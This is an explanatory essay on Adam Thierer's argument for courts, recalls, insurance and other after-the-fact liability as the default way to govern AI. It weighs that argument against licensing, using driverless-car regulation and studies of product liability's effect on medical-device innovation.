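# Adam Thierer's case for courts and after-the-fact liability as the default for governing AI

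## What does Thierer propose, and how would it work?

Adam Thierer is an American technology policy analyst who argues that people should be free to build and sell new technologies, including artificial intelligence, without first asking a government for permission. When a product does harm, he wants courts, consumer-protection agencies and insurers to deal with it afterwards under existing law. He developed the argument at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and later applied it to AI at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington. His own list of his writings on AI and robotics starts in 2013 and had well over a hundred items by April 2025.

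Governments can regulate a risky product through ex ante rules, which set conditions the maker must meet before or during sale, such as a licence, a safety audit or a written assessment of likely effects. They can also let the product reach the market and rely on ex post remedies, such as damages, recalls and consumer-protection cases, once someone has been harmed or deceived. Most industries are subject to both. A carmaker, for example, must meet federal safety standards before it sells a car, and a driver whose brakes fail can still sue. The dispute over AI is about which approach should be the default and who must justify departing from it.

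### The legal terms

Much of the after-the-fact side rests on common law, which judges develop case by case, unlike statutes, which legislatures pass. When a court decides a new kind of dispute, later courts either follow the ruling or explain why their own facts differ, and these decisions gradually form a rule. The most important branch here is tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which the injured person can sue for compensation.

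Tort law has two main standards for deciding who pays. Under negligence, a firm pays only if its failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A Rhode Island bill, S0358, comes close to strict liability. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, the bill would let injured non-users sue an AI system's developer whenever the system's conduct would count as negligent or intentional in a human. The developer might be liable even if it had taken considerable care.

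Product liability is the body of law on harm from goods. A manufacturing defect affects only the units that were made incorrectly, while a design defect is in the plan itself, so every unit has it. Failure to warn means that the maker did not tell buyers about a danger it knew of or should have known of. Design defects are likely to matter most for AI, since every copy of a program is the same. For several decades, courts could hold makers strictly liable for defective designs as well as for manufacturing defects. In 1998 the American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts, a guide for judges that courts often treat almost like a statute, moved design defects to a "risk-utility" comparison. The essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes that test as more like negligence than strict liability. Where courts follow the Restatement, someone injured by an AI system will usually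 have to show that its design was unreasonable, not just that it caused harm.

### The argument from 2014 to 2023

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) contrasts two attitudes that recur throughout his later work. Permissionless innovation is the view that society should allow new technologies by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. The precautionary principle, as Thierer words it, would hold innovations back until their developers can prove that they will not cause any harm. This version is more demanding than the one many supporters of precaution hold. They would restrict a risky activity before anyone has proved harm, but would not insist on proof of perfect safety.

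Thierer already preferred courts in 2014, when he wrote that if a harm needs correcting, after-the-fact measures, "especially via the common law", are typically superior to rules made in advance. He called the tort system "restitution-based, not permission-based", meaning that a firm may introduce a dangerous product without asking permission but must pay for the damage if a court holds it liable. Expecting to pay gives the firm a reason to make the next version safer.

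The enlarged edition of *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) added legal detail. Its short passage on torts now named strict liability, negligence, design defects, failure to warn and breach of warranty. It also quoted the Brookings scholar John Villasenor, who judged that courts had generally "gotten things right" on new product-liability questions. But the book's list of policies places litigation after patience, public education, voluntary safety and privacy work inside firms, and expiry dates of 18 months to two years on any new technology law. A diagram in the same chapter arranges possible responses to risk from outright prohibition to gradual adaptation, and it does not include lawsuits. The book discusses courts under a separate heading, on what to do when regulation is needed.

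In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) applied this framework to AI with few changes. They recommended that policymakers avoid prior restraints, base policy on evidence instead of worst cases, and prefer flexible remedies, including enforcement of existing norms through the common law. They added that AI poses a particular difficulty because the term covers voice recognition, fraud detection and medical diagnosis, so a rule that suits one application may stifle another.

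The larger addition was soft law, meaning standards, codes and official guidance that are not legally binding. Thierer's 2014 book had already praised voluntary codes, but between 2018 and 2021 he wrote or co-wrote several longer studies of soft law as a method of governing in its own right. In March 2023, *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (Thierer, 2023) restated the old choice between treating AI products as "guilty until proven innocent" and treating them as innocent until proven guilty. Its list of remedies began with soft law, private technical standards and meetings of interested parties, followed by recalls, consumer-protection law and the courts.

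A month later, in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer (2023) explained how the two layers fit together. Professional bodies and companies write codes of good practice, and federal agencies bring the parties together to revise them. Existing law and court-based remedies serve as a "backstop" when developers break their promises about safe, effective and fair algorithms. Once a company has publicly adopted a code, a consumer-protection agency can treat a breach of it as deception, and an injured person's lawyer can cite the code as evidence of what reasonable care required. The default and the burden of proof had not changed since 2014, but the courts now backed up voluntary rules that were supposed to handle most day-to-day governance.

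### The remedies on the 2023 list

The April 2023 study lists six kinds of remedy, which differ in who has to act. The first is consumer-protection enforcement, which belongs mainly to agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices. Thierer explains in the 2016 book that to call a practice unfair, the commission must find a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Speculative harm does not count. A deceptive practice might be advertising an accuracy or a safeguard that an AI system lacks. State attorneys general have similar powers. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* cites an advisory in which the Massachusetts attorney general explained how the state's consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws already apply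 to AI.

Agencies also handle recalls. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration covers vehicles, the Food and Drug Administration covers medical devices, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can recall any consumer product with a defect that poses a substantial risk of injury. Thierer's example is the February 2023 recall of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, in which Tesla sent a software update to more than 300,000 cars. A recall comes after sale, but it can still prevent further injuries. It also depends on owners responding. In a poll for the product safety commission, 80 per cent of consumers said they do everything a recall notice asks. Over-the-air software updates largely remove the need for owners to act.

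Courts handle common-law claims, which an injured person has to bring. These include negligence, design defects, failure to warn and breach of warranty (a claim that the product did not live up to the seller's assurances). Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) describes such suits against AI companies as "no longer hypothetical" and points to cases over chatbots and suicides. Thierer does not doubt that liability will reach AI, but he worries that it will be too great a burden. A later study from the R Street Institute repeats an old complaint that American tort law amounts to a "litigation tax".

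Courts also enforce property and contract law. A landowner can sue for trespass by a drone or a delivery robot. A business customer can sue for breach of contract if a product doesn't perform as the supplier promised, and many customers with the same grievance can join in a class action. But someone who has no contract with the maker, such as a pedestrian knocked down by a robot, has to rely on tort law.

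Insurers can act without waiting for a judge or an official. An insurer that expects to pay claims will ask questions before it sells a policy, and may charge more or refuse cover depending on the answers. Thierer cites the precedent of cybersecurity, where insurers' demands helped push organisations to improve their ransomware defences. He expects insurance for algorithmic harm to grow as lawsuits increase.

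The last entry covers existing statutes. The Civil Rights Act, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act apply to an employer that uses an algorithm to help reject applicants. Other statutes cover credit, housing, health records, financial data and information about children. The roles of agencies and courts vary by statute. A worker can sue under the Civil Rights Act, but only public authorities can enforce the federal health-privacy law. Some duties also apply in advance, such as the children's privacy statute's requirement that a website obtain a parent's consent before it collects a young child's data. Thierer would therefore leave some advance duties in force, and he objects mainly to adding new ones specifically for AI.

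Much of Thierer's scheme therefore depends on agencies. They can open an investigation before anyone sues, demand documents and get a product changed across a whole market. A court has to wait for a claim, but it can compensate the person who was hurt, and its ruling guides later cases. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, a June 2023 filing to the Commerce Department, Thierer relied on agencies at least as much as on courts. He counted more than 2.1 million civilian federal employees and over 430 federal departments, and urged officials to examine what the existing government could already do before they created anything new.

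### Where the default gives way

Thierer describes permissionless innovation as "not an absolutist position". In his 2016 book, he accepts that precaution is sometimes necessary, especially against catastrophic and irreversible harm, but asks its advocates to show through a benefit-cost analysis why experiments should stop. When a rule is necessary, he would rather require disclosure than restrict the product. Thierer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that constraints should be "the last resort, not the first". They would exempt some kinds of AI from new rules entirely and have policymakers study what oversight suits kinds that pose more direct risks to health or safety. They also thought extra public scrutiny might be appropriate for software that guides policing or criminal sentencing, because the state is using it.

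In the April 2023 study, Thierer concedes a little more, writing that some advance constraints "may eventually become more necessary" and that Congress could adjust existing laws if "novel or persistent problems" develop. The June filing applies the same order of preference to audits, which he says government should encourage but not force. So he accepts advance rules, but only as a last resort. It is less clear how long a government should wait, since a problem must already have gone on for some time to count as persistent.

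### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to sell driverless cars when its engineers find that the software sometimes fails to recognise a stopped vehicle in heavy rain. A $2 million fix would eliminate the danger. Without it, there is a 1 per cent chance that crashes will cause $500 million in total losses over the life of the fleet. The company skips the fix, the crashes happen, and one of the injured passengers sues for negligence.

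The passenger has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, failed in it, and thereby caused an injury that money can compensate. Duty is easy, since a carmaker owes care to the people who ride in its cars. The failure of care is the harder part, and a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, who set it out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, gives it a structure. Care is lacking if its burden is smaller than the loss it could be expected to prevent:

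B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the loss without it, and L the size of the loss. The company saved 2 million dollars and left an expected loss of 0.01 × 500 million, or 5 million. Since 2 million is less than 5 million, skipping the fix was negligent. Juries seldom work through the formula, and judges usually tell them only to ask what a reasonable person would have done. A design-defect claim under the risk-utility test would depend on much the same comparison, with the fix as the safer alternative design.

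The passenger's lawyers have to get these numbers through discovery, the stage before trial at which each side must hand over relevant documents, and then need experts to explain the vehicle's logs. Her negligence claim depends heavily on the probability. The company breaks even at 0.4 per cent, because 0.004 × 500 million is 2 million. If its experts persuade the jury that the chance was only 0.3 per cent, the expected loss falls to 1.5 million, the omission counts as reasonable, and she loses the claim however bad her injuries are. Under strict liability, she would not have to prove that the omission was unreasonable.

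She must also show that the fix would have prevented the crash and that no other fault or driver caused it. If she succeeds, or if the company settles because it expects her to, the company compensates her for her medical costs, lost earnings and pain. If an internal memo shows that managers knowingly traded off the danger against the 2 million dollars, the company could also have to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish it.

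The company's insurer pays up to the limit of the policy and then reconsiders its prices. An insurer that knew of the flaw and covered the whole loss would have had to charge at least 5 million dollars in premium for this risk alone. The fix would have removed that charge and left the company 3 million dollars better off. Liability is supposed to prevent harm in this way as well as pay for it, but this works only if the insurer can see the flaw or the company expects the claims to succeed. If injured people recover less than 40 per cent of their losses, because some never sue and others cannot prove their case, the company can expect to pay out less than the 2 million dollars it saved by not fixing the flaw.

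Under a licensing regime, the company would have to satisfy an agency before it sold any cars. If the examiners found the flaw, they could require the fix and prevent the crashes. If they missed it, the passenger might still end up in court. Firms whose software had no such flaw would also have to wait for approval. Thierer cites a federal estimate that certifying aircraft, one suggested model for driverless cars, typically takes three to five years. An agency could also demand more than a negligence court would. If the fix had cost 8 million dollars, leaving it out would have passed Hand's test, but the agency could still have kept the car off the road. Licensing would also require the company to show that its software was safe, rather than leaving the passenger to show in court that it was unsafe.

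## Why does Thierer expect courts to do better than rules made in advance?

Thierer's case rests on five claims. First, regulators cannot foresee most of the harms a new technology will cause. Second, technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules for it. Third, delay also harms people, because a life-saving product cannot help anyone while it waits for approval. Fourth, judges can apply old law to new products. Fifth, firms build safer products when they expect lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and bad publicity. A reader could accept some of these claims and reject others. Thierer often states them briefly, and the fuller reasoning comes from legal scholars who share much of his outlook.

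### What regulators can know, and what judges can

The claim about foresight goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that useful knowledge is scattered among many people and that no central planner can collect it. The law professor Gregory Dickinson applies this to AI in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). To write the best possible rules for driverless cars, legislators would have to understand the sensors and software, how drivers in different towns treat traffic norms, how much risk each person would accept for convenience, and how local roads and weather affect the machines. Experts might supply the engineering knowledge, but people often discover their preferences only when they have to choose. Dickinson adds that after at least a century of interest in the question, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, and he sees little hope of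 wise rules for generative AI today.

This is a good argument against a regulator who wants the best rule for everybody, but most safety rules are less ambitious. An official can require brakes to work in the rain without knowing how much risk each driver would accept. Dickinson's own history of the elevator includes such rules. By 1905, some American statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors. There were also sillier rules, such as a Minnesota law that required elevator attendants to hold a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. That law suited the operators' union. Dickinson grants that unwise safety standards are not the main danger. He worries more that organised interests will shape the rules and that the rules will stay in force after the machines they were written for are gone.

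Judges have an advantage over regulators because they rule on something that has already happened and hear from two sides with opposing reasons to dig up the facts. But a court applying a negligence test shares much of the regulator's ignorance. To use Learned Hand's formula, it has to estimate the cost of a precaution and the probability of the harm, much as an agency would. Epstein (2019), in *Liability Rules in the Internet of Things*, writes that making these estimates could cost more than the sum in dispute, and he doubts that courts have ever really applied the formula. For accidents between strangers he prefers strict liability, where the court asks who hit whom and who broke the rules of the road, and each party decides which precautions are worth their cost. Hayek's point therefore favours strict liability over negligence, which fits poorly with Thierer's worry that liability will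 become too heavy.

Dickinson accepts that AI adds its own difficulty, because the cause of an accident can be hard to identify. A driverless car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and hit another vehicle. The cause could be a programmer's choice, poor training data or an unexpected interaction between several subsystems. He suggests that even a detailed investigation, like the one after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, may not separate the human failures from the technical ones.

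Courts can leave the loss with the injured person or hold the maker strictly liable. They can also presume carelessness when that kind of accident ordinarily happens only through carelessness, a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In 2013, a federal court let litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars go ahead even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the precise software bug.

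Dickinson also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would call an AI system's conduct reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of everyone who does the same task, human or machine. Suppose human drivers do 90 per cent of the driving and cause 10 injuries over a given distance, while existing AI systems do the other 10 per cent and cause 2 injuries over the same distance. The weighted average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so a new system that causes 5 injuries passes. If AI systems later do 90 per cent of the driving, the average drops to 2.8 and the same system fails. The court would need good accident statistics, but it wouldn't need anyone to explain how the neural network works internally.

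Dickinson does not choose among these options and says several could work, but they would distribute losses very differently. Until a state's courts settle on one, neither the company nor the person it injures can be sure who will pay.

### Are courts faster than legislatures?

Thierer and others call the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of lawmaking the "pacing problem". In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer (2022) describes how technology bills compete with everything else for time on Congress's short legislative calendar. By the time members begin to understand one problem, a more pressing one has displaced it. Congress then leaves the hard questions to agencies, which have procedural delays of their own. Officials also rarely revisit a rule once it exists. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte,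 which found that agencies had never updated 68 per cent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 per cent only once. Some of the regulations that were never updated may be obsolete, but others may still work, which makes the figure weaker evidence of a problem than it first appears.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) give a clearer example in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*. Two state bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, treated the computing power used to train a model as a sign of how dangerous it might be. Dickinson and Frazier object that thresholds meant for a few very large models will soon cover many more. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its final version partly avoids the problem. Its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The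 Paypers, November 2026), so a small company will not come under them just because computing has become cheaper.

Dickinson recounts the history of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 against hackers who broke into government computers and extended in 1996 to practically any machine connected to the internet. By the 2000s, an employee who checked personal email at work had arguably committed a federal offence. Lower courts disagreed for decades about what it meant to exceed "authorized access". The Supreme Court settled the matter only in 2021, when it ruled six to three that a police officer had not broken the law by searching a licence-plate database for personal reasons, because he was entitled to use it.

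Dickinson is partly right to blame Congress for the vague wording, but the courts were slow too. They were interpreting a statute in that case, but common law has not always moved quickly either. The California Supreme Court set out strict liability for defective products in 1963, the American Law Institute adopted it in its guide for judges in 1965, and nearly all the other states followed over the next few decades. A court must also wait for somebody to suffer harm, sue, refuse to settle and appeal.

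Dickinson and Frazier concede that courts are slow and sometimes inconsistent, but reply that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is locking in a mistake. This gives up the argument from speed and leaves a better one about correcting errors. A judge who thinks an earlier ruling fits badly can often distinguish the new case on its facts, whereas changing a statute takes another legislative majority. Legislators can narrow this difference with expiry dates, compulsory reviews, and "sunrise" clauses that keep a law from taking effect until the agency has the expertise to enforce it. Dickinson and Frazier recommend all three but doubt that politicians have the patience for them. They would still accept narrow, temporary statutes for new risks that common law cannot handle.

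Flexibility also has a drawback. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, who showed that precise rules take more work to write, while broad standards such as "reasonable care" take more work to apply, because someone must decide afterwards what they require. A rule therefore makes more sense the more often a situation recurs. Montana used a reasonableness standard instead of a numerical speed limit between 1995 and 1998, and Dickinson accepts that most drivers would rather have the number. A young AI company without a legal department might also prefer a precise rule.

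### The victims of delay

John Villasenor notes in his Brookings paper on driverless cars that more than 33,000 people died on American roads in 2012. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, more people will die for every year those cars are delayed. Dickinson explains why an agency might undercount these deaths. The public blames Food and Drug Administration officials when they approve a drug that turns out to be harmful, but nobody loses a job when they delay a good drug, because the patients who die without it are hard to identify.

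The size of the loss depends on assumptions that are easy to set out. Suppose that without a licensing requirement, automated cars would cover 1 per cent of American road miles and cause half as many deaths per mile as human drivers. With 33,000 deaths a year, one year's delay costs

33,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 165 lives,

and four years' delay at the same level costs 660. But if the cars were twice as deadly as human drivers, each year on the road would add 330 deaths, and the delay would have prevented them. The argument works only for a product that is in fact safer than what it replaces, and finding that out is the purpose of a safety review. Thierer could answer that only use on real roads will produce the evidence. A limited trial would also produce it, at less risk than an unrestricted launch.

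Epstein accepts the point about delay but still wants licensing. He insists that regulators should compare a new machine with the dangerous technology it replaces, and he criticises American environmental reviews for trying to resolve every uncertainty before a project starts. But he writes that nobody wants a system in which anyone may use the highway as long as they pay for the harm they cause. Many of the people responsible cannot pay, and no sum makes up for a death. A private injunction, a court order to stop a dangerous activity, does not help with road accidents because nobody knows in advance which driver will injure them. Epstein therefore wants the state to decide who may drive which vehicle and under what conditions. He thinks that novelty should make no difference to liability for past harm but matters a great deal in regulating uncertain future harm. Thierer's April 2023 study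 cites Epstein's paper in support of common-law remedies, which the paper does support, but alongside licensing.

### Old law and new products

Villasenor's Brookings paper makes the main argument that courts can handle liability for new technology. He thinks judges have a good record with new products, so he sees no need to settle every liability question before driverless cars go on sale. He shows how existing legal categories would apply. If a company tests automatic brakes only on dry roads, a person hurt on a wet road can sue for negligence. A harder case is a car that hands control back to its driver at short notice. The injured person would argue the design should have given more warning, and the company would reply that costly extra sensors would have gained almost no time. A court can weigh these claims with the risk-utility test it already uses for other products.

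These examples show that an injured person could state a claim, but not that they could win it at a bearable cost. In Villasenor's account, legislatures also helped shape product liability, which developed through a cycle of court decisions, American Law Institute guides, revisions to the commercial code and state statutes. He identifies one way common law might go wrong. An Illinois court wrote in 1996 that a manufacturer is not liable for later modifications to its product unless they were reasonably foreseeable. Once kits for making cars driverless become common, such conversions will be foreseeable, and a carmaker could have to pay for defects in equipment it never made. Villasenor wants state statutes to prevent this. He opposes any attempt by Congress to displace state tort law, because Congress would have to guess the right standard and would impose its mistakes on every state. But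 he expects the country to need national safety standards for automated vehicles in the long term, and thinks state courts would probably use them as a benchmark.

Existing law fits best when the injury is familiar. ChatGPT once falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. No person wrote that sentence, but Dickinson, drawing on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that defamation law has never required a human author. A claimant needs to show a false and damaging statement, publication and some fault. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case on liability for a telephone directory that misprinted a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Similarly, a developer could be liable for a defective design, or for continuing to publish a falsehood after learning of it.

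An old rule sometimes has to be abandoned. Epstein gives the example of land ownership, which once extended upwards without limit. Under that rule, aircraft would have trespassed on every property they crossed, so judges or legislators had to take the upper airspace away from landowners. He thinks such cases are rare and that connected devices do not require a similar change.

### What makes a firm careful

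Thierer says that common law gives developers "powerful incentives" to improve safety, but offers little evidence beyond the example of cybersecurity insurance. The Brookings paper has better evidence for the role of insurance. In 2012, the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body, studied Volvo's automatic braking system, City Safety. Owners of the XC60 with the system had 15 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 33 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Insurers who have this data can charge less to cover the safer car, which gives other manufacturers a reason to copy the braking system. The study does not show that fear of lawsuits led Volvo to develop it.

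Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is a more revealing case. Carmakers introduced it in the mid-1990s without waiting for a mandate, as Thierer would predict. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that it saved more than 2,200 lives between 2008 and 2010. The federal government made it compulsory for new light vehicles from 2011. This advance rule came after carmakers had experimented and the benefits were known, and it put the system in cars whose makers might otherwise have left it out.

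Epstein says the threat of liability works badly for complex construction, where a serious error can enter at any stage. Builders therefore rely on routine inspections backed by insurance, and public inspectors sometimes check the work as well. The same reasoning could apply to a large AI system, where a fault in the training data may not show until the product is in use.

### Driverless cars from 2016 to 2026

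Thierer combines these claims in his main case study, on automated vehicles. In September 2016, NHTSA published its first policy on these vehicles and said it was considering requiring approval before sale, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. NHTSA acknowledged that this would require new legislation and far more staff. It also noted that aircraft certification usually took three to five years, the figure Thierer cites, but that the Boeing 787 had taken eight years and 200,000 hours of staff time.

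Thierer uses these numbers to show how long the public might have waited. Spread over eight years, 200,000 hours is the work of about a dozen full-time employees, which is modest for a new airliner. Boeing was also still designing and testing the aircraft for most of that time, so regulators did not cause the whole delay. Such a process would be more worrying for software, which a company may want to change every few weeks. An agency that had to approve each significant update could delay fixes as well as new features.

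The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, moved away from the idea. It issued voluntary guidance in 2017 and 2018, numbered 2.0 and 3.0 like software versions, which used "should consider" in place of the "shall" and "must" of older rules. In 2019, it set up a council to work with developers of new kinds of transport, and the Biden administration mostly kept the same approach. NHTSA could still investigate crashes and order recalls, as it did with Tesla's driving software in 2023. Thierer concluded that this arrangement could be a model for other uses of AI, though he allowed that major safety lapses might change the position. He hardly mentions lawsuits in this account, which describes oversight through federal officials, voluntary standards and the power of recall.

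States were also regulating, some of them in advance. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needed permission before it could operate in California, rather than just having to answer for any harm later. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering the vehicles to the public. Carrying paying passengers also requires permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo received its permit to test without a driver in October 2018. In August 2023, the commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

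That is almost five years, about as long as the aircraft process that NHTSA had considered. In Arizona, which required much less in advance, Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. The gap supports Thierer's complaint about delay, although San Francisco's dense streets are also harder to drive. But California issued its permits in stages, and the cars gathered experience between them, so the companies were not waiting for a single decision.

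Waymo's safety record since then is impressive. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The distance is still too short to show much about deaths, because Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and human drivers would have been expected to have only about three over the same distance. But the injury results strongly support the claim that delaying such technology leaves people to be hurt, and Waymo achieved them without federal approval before sale. They don't show that courts made the cars safe, because Waymo built much of this record under California's permits.

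On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Tort law was of little use here because there was no injured person to bring a claim. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that the company also issued two recalls that month, one of which did not yet have a fix.

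## What have lawsuits shown so far, and can there be too many?

Thierer wants courts to deal with harm after it happens, but he has long feared that Americans will sue too often. He set out both views in a June 2016 article for Slate, *When the Trial Lawyers Come for the Robot Cars*. His first answer to who pays when a driverless car crashes was "Just leave it to the tort system." He expected courts to hold liable whoever knew most about the cars and had the most control over them, which would increasingly mean manufacturers and fleet operators. Those firms would buy more insurance. Much of the article discusses what Congress might do if lawsuits became excessive.

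Thierer thinks the American rule on legal fees encourages people to file weak claims. Each side usually pays its own lawyers, whoever wins, so a company that would have to spend $200,000 to defeat a claim saves money by settling for anything less, even when it is certain to win. If enough weak claims were filed to slow the spread of driverless cars, he would have Congress consider limiting the makers' liability.

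His model is the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which Congress passed after lawsuits against manufacturers threatened to cause vaccine shortages. A family that believes a vaccine injured its child must first claim from a federal fund, financed by a small tax on vaccines. The family has to prove only that the vaccine caused the injury, not that the manufacturer was careless or the vaccine was defective. For some listed injuries, the law presumes that the vaccine was the cause. In return, the law protects the manufacturer from most lawsuits.

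Thierer would let the tort system run its course before trying anything similar for cars. In April 2023, he cited the article again to support his worry that liability would be too heavy. He doesn't say in either place how many lawsuits would be too many, or how anyone could tell whether lawsuits were slowing adoption, rather than other factors such as high prices or public distrust.

The fund would also have to be larger than he suggests. He writes of compensating the victims of a "handful" of accidents, but he also cites a forecast that automated cars would save almost 22,000 lives a year once they made up 90 per cent of the fleet. Roughly 33,000 people a year were dying on the roads at the time, so some 11,000 deaths a year would remain. Driverless cars would not be involved in all of them, but a no-fault fund could still face thousands of claims a year.

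### The trial lawyers' reply

The American Association for Justice, the national association of trial lawyers, answered Thierer in *Driven to Safety* (2017). It approvingly quoted his advice to leave matters to the tort system and attacked the vaccine model. Its members make their living from lawsuits, but several of its arguments can be checked.

The association pointed out that the 1986 vaccine law was a response to shortages, whereas 19 major manufacturers were already planning automated or nearly automated vehicles. Google, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz had promised to accept full liability for their cars. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since expanded without a vaccine-style fund to protect it, which supports the association's argument.

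The association also argued that immunity weakens the incentive to improve a product. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the 1986 law bars claims over a vaccine's design. The vaccine in that case had not been updated for more than half a century, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that nobody would now ensure manufacturers kept up with scientific advances. A similar rule for driverless cars would bar design-defect claims, which are the most important kind for software.

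The association's complaint that the vaccine fund compensates fewer than one in three injured claimants is weaker. The rate could be low because the fund is too strict, or because vaccines did not cause many of the injuries. The association has better evidence on no-fault car insurance, under which drivers claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the crash. Researchers at the RAND Corporation found that over 20 years, premiums in no-fault states rose to 50 per cent above those in states that kept ordinary tort liability.

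### Do lawsuits stop firms from inventing?

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have produced much of the evidence on this question. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, start with a simple model of a firm deciding how hard to work on a new technology. Let *b* be the profit it expects from a technology before liability, *r* the probability that the technology injures someone, and *H* the expected cost to the firm of an injury, allowing for the chance that nobody sues. Its expected profit is then *b* − *rH*. If the firm wants its research to succeed with probability *x*, it has to spend *x*²/2. The most profitable choice of *x*, where N is the new technology and O the old one, is

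x* = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N) × H

Suppose a new technology adds 0.2 to profit but raises the probability of injury by 0.1. If *H* is 1, the firm chooses 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If *H* is 2, it chooses zero and drops the project. If the technology instead lowers the probability of injury by 0.1, the firm chooses 0.3 when *H* is 1 and 0.4 when *H* is 2. Heavier liability therefore discourages the more dangerous technology and encourages the safer one.

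This is less reassuring for driverless cars than it sounds, because a carmaker counts only the injuries it may have to pay for. Suppose ordinary cars injure 100 people and the maker is liable for five, because drivers are responsible for the rest. If driverless cars injured 20 people and the maker were liable for all of them, injuries would fall by 80 per cent but the maker's liability would quadruple. Thierer's fear therefore makes sense even if nobody files a frivolous claim. The maker can recover some of the cost through higher prices, since its customers no longer need to insure themselves as drivers.

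Medical implants are the clearest case of lawsuits discouraging invention. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by a company called Vitek began to fail, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then filed more than 600 lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had earned only a few thousand dollars from them. DuPont won every case, but doing so took ten years and cost more than $40 million. It stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other large suppliers left the market too.

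Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on other implants, such as heart valves and replacement joints. They compared patents for these devices with patents for non-implanted medical devices from 1985 to 1995. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant makers, who could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that the shortage of materials caused the decline, rather than a general fear of implants. Congress exempted the suppliers from most liability in 1998, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that losing these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any harm the devices would have done.

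Courts reached the right result for DuPont every time, and suppliers still left the market. Making losers pay the winner's costs would not have helped much, because few injured patients could have repaid a share of DuPont's $40 million in costs. That rule would also have deterred people with good claims from suing.

The second case concerns CT scanners, which build images of the body from X-rays. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation, and the New York Times published over 20 articles on this and similar accidents. In Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, Galasso and Luo report that patent applications related to radiation safety rose by more than 100 per cent relative to other patents for the same kinds of equipment between 2005–09 and 2010–15. Manufacturers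 also revived an old method of building images that could cut doses by as much as 80 to 90 per cent.

The difference arose because scanner makers could make their own machines safer and sell them to hospitals that now cared about radiation. DuPont could not easily tell a careful implant maker from a careless one and had almost nothing to gain by staying in the market. But courts had cleared the scanner makers because the hospitals had set the machines up wrongly, so the scanner case is good evidence for Thierer's claim that bad publicity makes firms careful, but poor evidence that liability does.

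Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a large group of product liability lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device of the kind at issue. Applications for other kinds of device did not drop, and the effect ended soon after the litigation did. Patenting did not slow down, and devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. In AI, however, a similar seven-year slowdown could cover several generations of models.

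For 20 years, the Food and Drug Administration collected reports of injuries from about 100 kinds of device in a database that it did not disclose. Galasso and Luo found that whether such reports were public substantially affected the likelihood of litigation. Courts may therefore need a reporting rule, set in advance, to fill the role Thierer gives them.

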